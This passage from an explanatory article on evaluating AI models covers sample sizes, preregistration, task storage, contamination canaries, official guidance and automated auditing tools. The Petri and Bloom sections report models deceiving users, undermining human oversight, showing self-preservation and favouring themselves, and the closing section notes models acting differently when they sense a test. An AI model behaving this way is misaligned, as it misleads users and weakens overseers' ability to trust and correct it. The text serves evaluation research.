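| 40% | 19 |

ACD's 31 families would be too few for this purpose, even if they were fresh. FailureScope came close to the required number, with 1,098 new tasks for 15 clusters, an average of 73 per cluster. Comparing two measured rates takes more tasks, because both are uncertain. Telling 55 percent from 70 percent on two separate sets of tasks would take about 162 tasks in each set.

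The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Five attempts at one task don't count as five tasks, and neither do five versions of one problem with different numbers. If each problem has m versions, and r is the correlation between results on versions of the same problem, the number of tasks has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the test would need about 285 tasks instead of 77. It's usually better to write more distinct problems than more versions of each one.

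Even then, the success rate on these 77 problems isn't quite the success rate on all problems that fit the definition. Another publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Executive Gov reports that, according to NIST, the two can differ and need different calculations. NIST demonstrated a statistical method on the results of 22 models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. For the five-step claim, accuracy on the wider population matters more than accuracy on these 77 problems.

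### Setting the decision rule before the main run

With 77 tasks, the rule could count the claim as confirmed if GPT-4o solves 45 or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 70 percent would score that low only about 2 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 55 percent would score that low a little over three-quarters of the time. This is slightly below the planned 80 percent because the formula is an approximation.

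Now suppose GPT-4o solves 50 of the 77, or 65 percent. This neither confirms nor refutes the claim, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 76 percent. The plan should specify what the team does in that case, such as writing a larger set of new problems and judging the claim on those alone. Adding a few problems at a time until the result confirms the claim would make a false confirmation much more likely.

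Researchers call this kind of advance commitment preregistration. The Network describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and a draft of the report before evaluators get the model ready for testing. Drafting the report first forces the team to decide how it would describe a disappointing result.

### Storing a version that others can run

A test is easier to repeat if its instructions and scoring rule are in one file. ACD's task families use a simplified version of the METR Task Standard, an open format for packaging tasks that the AI evaluation organization METR published in 2024. Each family defines its tasks, instructions and scoring rule in three functions, called `get_tasks`, `get_instructions` and `score`.

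A program that can run one of these files can run them all, on any model. But the format doesn't prevent badly worded problems. It also leaves out the temperature, the token limit and, for open-ended tasks, the separate judge model that `score` calls, all of which can change the score. If the judge model's developer updates or withdraws it, the same file may give different results. The stored version should therefore include the settings, the judge's exact version and prompt, and all its verdicts.

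The Network recommends three-part version numbers such as 1.0.0, with the parts standing for major design changes, smaller adjustments and bug fixes. A corrected answer key would count only as a bug fix, but it can change every model's score. The team then has to rescore earlier results, which it can do only if it kept the models' full replies.

The tasks should also stay out of later models' training data. DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) describes one safeguard from NIST's draft guidance, a unique string of characters called a canary. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on the test file. Keeping the tasks secret offers stronger protection. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI, which supplies AI data and evaluations, worked with a NIST centre on a test of 600 chemistry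 questions and withheld the data because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on datasets it keeps sealed off. Outside experts can submit datasets, though the programme is starting with image-processing models in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

### What official guidance leaves to the evaluator

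NIST's main document on this subject is AI 800-2, a draft published in January 2026 and open for public comment until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft states that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Five-step calculations fit this description, but many of the tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for ACD don't, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation.

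The Network's guidance, published in July, builds on the NIST draft but covers only existing evaluations. It explicitly leaves out how to build new ones and how to interpret the results, and it also omits tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A team that has found a pattern on a map can therefore use the guidance for settings, pilots and records, but needs another source for how to define and write the tasks.

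### Running GPT-4o's tasks on Llama 3 8B

Lu and colleagues suggest that an archive can serve as a repeatable test for other models. When they gave all 1,330 of GPT-4o's families to Llama 3 8B, it did worse in almost every area. The gap was wide on tasks with several steps of reasoning and narrower on imaginative writing.

Separate runs, with difficulty adapted to each model, can hide such gaps. In its own run, Llama 3 8B passed 92.1 percent of the coding families, close to GPT-4o's 95.0 percent.

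A set of tasks adapted to GPT-4o is still an uneven way to compare models:

- Some tasks may be far too hard for a weaker model, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If Llama 3 8B fails nearly everything in a cluster, the result doesn't show which easier tasks it could do.
- A much stronger model might pass almost everything. GPT-4o's 89 percent leaves little room above it.
- The scientist model looked for GPT-4o's weaknesses and had no reason to look for Llama's. The separate run on Llama 3 8B turned up failures such as rotating a 3×3 grid of numbers.
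- GPT-4o's scores come from the discovery run and include its unlucky failures. A fair comparison would test GPT-4o again too.

A better design would run both models on both archives, the 1,330 families written for GPT-4o and the 1,395 written for Llama 3 8B. If GPT-4o is ahead on both, tailoring can't fully explain its lead. If each model does better on the tasks written for it, the comparison depends on which model the tasks were written for. This design would work less well for newer models, because Lu and colleagues published the archives on GitHub and later models may have been trained on them.

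### Choosing the next test with ACE

Producing fresh tasks takes a lot of resources, so it helps to choose carefully which pattern to test next. ACE, the system in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), chooses automatically, using its estimates of performance across a space of capabilities.

If a model does well on both fractions and percentages, a test on ratios probably won't add much. If it does well on fractions and badly on probability, a test on a topic between the two would be more useful.

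This is an efficient way to survey a large area, but an estimate can't replace a direct test. The estimate assumes that a model will get similar results on similar capabilities, but models can fail abruptly. GPT-4o might do well on tasks with four steps and badly on tasks with five. ACE also chooses tests based on earlier results, so a weakness it finds still needs a test with a fixed plan.

### Exploring with Petri, then measuring with Bloom

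Anthropic has published separate tools for exploring and measuring how a model behaves, rather than how well it solves problems. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which one AI agent tests another model in long conversations with simulated users and software. In tests of 14 models, starting from 111 short instructions, Petri drew out behaviour such as deceiving users and undermining human oversight. Anthropic had already used it to evaluate Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

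Petri finds examples but isn't designed to measure how common they are. That is the purpose of Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released two months later. A researcher names and describes one behaviour, and Bloom works in four stages:

1. A model reads the description and any examples, and explains what the behaviour is and how it might appear.
2. It invents scenarios that could bring the behaviour out.
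3. An agent plays through each scenario with the tested model, simulating the user and any software.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. For their published results, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation. They ran 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and repeated this three times.

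Unlike a fixed test, Bloom by default generates new scenarios on each run from the same configuration file, called the seed, so a later model can't have memorized them. Results vary between runs, but Gupta and colleagues found that the variation was generally small. They recommend always reporting the seed with the results. Bloom can also give every model the same prompts when the conversation has only one question and answer.

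To check that Bloom detects what it should, researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as often. A test for any discovered pattern could include a check like this, because a test that misses a deliberately planted weakness will probably miss a natural one.

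The judge model was less thoroughly checked. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86, but the comparison used only 40 conversations across 12 behaviours, three or four per behaviour. Anyone measuring a new behaviour should score a few dozen conversations by hand to check the judge.

The choice of agent also affects the result. For one of the planted behaviours, using GPT-5 as the agent produced a gap of about 1 point between the instructed model and the ordinary one, while other agents produced gaps of about 6 points. A low rate can therefore mean that the agent was bad at bringing the behaviour out. A high rate doesn't show how often ordinary users would see the behaviour, because the agent is trying to provoke it.

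Gupta and colleagues turned one of Anthropic's published findings into a repeatable test. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model, assessed whether Claude models favour themselves when choosing between options, and found Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. The researchers gave Bloom examples that resembled this test, used it to generate new scenarios, and got the same ranking of four Claude models. If all rankings were equally likely, this match would happen by chance one time in 24. The exact percentages differed between the two tests.

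The test also revealed that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it had more room to reason, mostly because it more often recognized the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

### What a map can decide

A map is most useful for deciding what to do next.

| On ACD's map | What to do |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o passed 17 of 31 families on advanced mathematics | State a claim and test it on fresh tasks |
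| GPT-4o failed 31 families on puzzles | Read the failures, look for a common fault and confirm it before fixing it |
| GPT-4o passed all 41 families on legal texts | Ask a lawyer to read the answers |
| The map has no cluster on computer security | Ask security specialists to write tests |

When a developer tries to fix a confirmed weakness, rerunning the same test can show whether the fix worked. But if the developer trains the model on the test tasks, a better score may only mean that the model has learned those tasks. It's safer to train on separate tasks and keep the test for the final check. The easier control tasks also show whether the fix damaged something that used to work.

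The failures a map reveals are more useful for a release decision than the successes. If testing on fresh tasks confirms that a model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, that alone can justify delaying the release or restricting the model's use. But a high success rate in every cluster can't justify going ahead, since the map may have gaps.

### What a map can't rule out

When ACD's main run ended, about 20 percent of GPT-4o's proposals were still new, compared with an average of 26.6 percent over the whole run. If the rate stayed at 20 percent, another 5,000 proposals would add about 1,000 families.

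A rate of zero would mean only that this scientist model had stopped generating tasks that GPT-4o classified as new. The map could still be incomplete. For the same subject model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated many tasks that GPT-4o never did.

ACD's setup also ruled out testing some abilities. Lu and colleagues used only text tasks with a single reply, and they told the scientist model not to use the internet or the file system in its code. These precautions were sensible, but because of them ACD couldn't have found out whether GPT-4o can break into a computer over a network.

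A test aimed at a dangerous ability gives better evidence that the ability is absent than a gap on a map does, but it can't prove it. Suppose specialists write 77 independent tasks and the model fails them all. With 95 percent confidence, its true success rate on tasks like these is below about 3.8 percent. If the rate were 3.8 percent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

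The true rate could also be higher with better prompts, more time or additional tools. The Network warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested, sometimes without any mention of this in their output. Evaluators should therefore report what they tried, for example that a model solved none of 77 tasks in five attempts each without internet access, rather than that it "cannot" do something dangerous.
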